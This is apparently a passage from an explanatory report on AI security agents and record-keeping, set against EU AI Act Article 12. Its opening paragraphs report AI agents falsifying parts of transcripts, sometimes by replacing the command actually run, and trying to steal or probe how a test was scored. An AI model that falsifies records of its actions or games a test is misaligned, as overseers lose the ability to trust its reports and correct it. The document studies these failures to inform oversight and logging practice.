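Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI. They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, sometimes by replacing the command that ran with a different one. Checking actions against the target system catches this kind of falsification. They also had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate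 for its own analysis agents.

The two accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred from the recovered actions that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A company can decide which credentials to revoke without knowing the motive, because the same credentials are exposed either way.

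### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and lifts. The EU postponed the requirement to these dates in July 2026. More detailed requirements, such as logging the start and end of each use, apply only to remote biometric identification.

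Most security agents are probably outside these rules. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, which probably rules out an agent that only protects a power company's network. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also narrows "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

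An agent's other functions could change the answer. If it also monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, for example to find insider threats, it may fall under Annex III's employment category. An agent that also controls safety equipment in a power station is not solely a cybersecurity tool.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require tamper-evident logs or links between each action and its evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs don't satisfy the article where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation and weak oversight. The minimum retention period is also short, at six months for companies that use a high-risk system, according to *Record-Keeping*, BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes. If a SOC deleted its traces after six months and discovered a false log entry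 in the eighth, it could no longer find the actions that relied on that entry.
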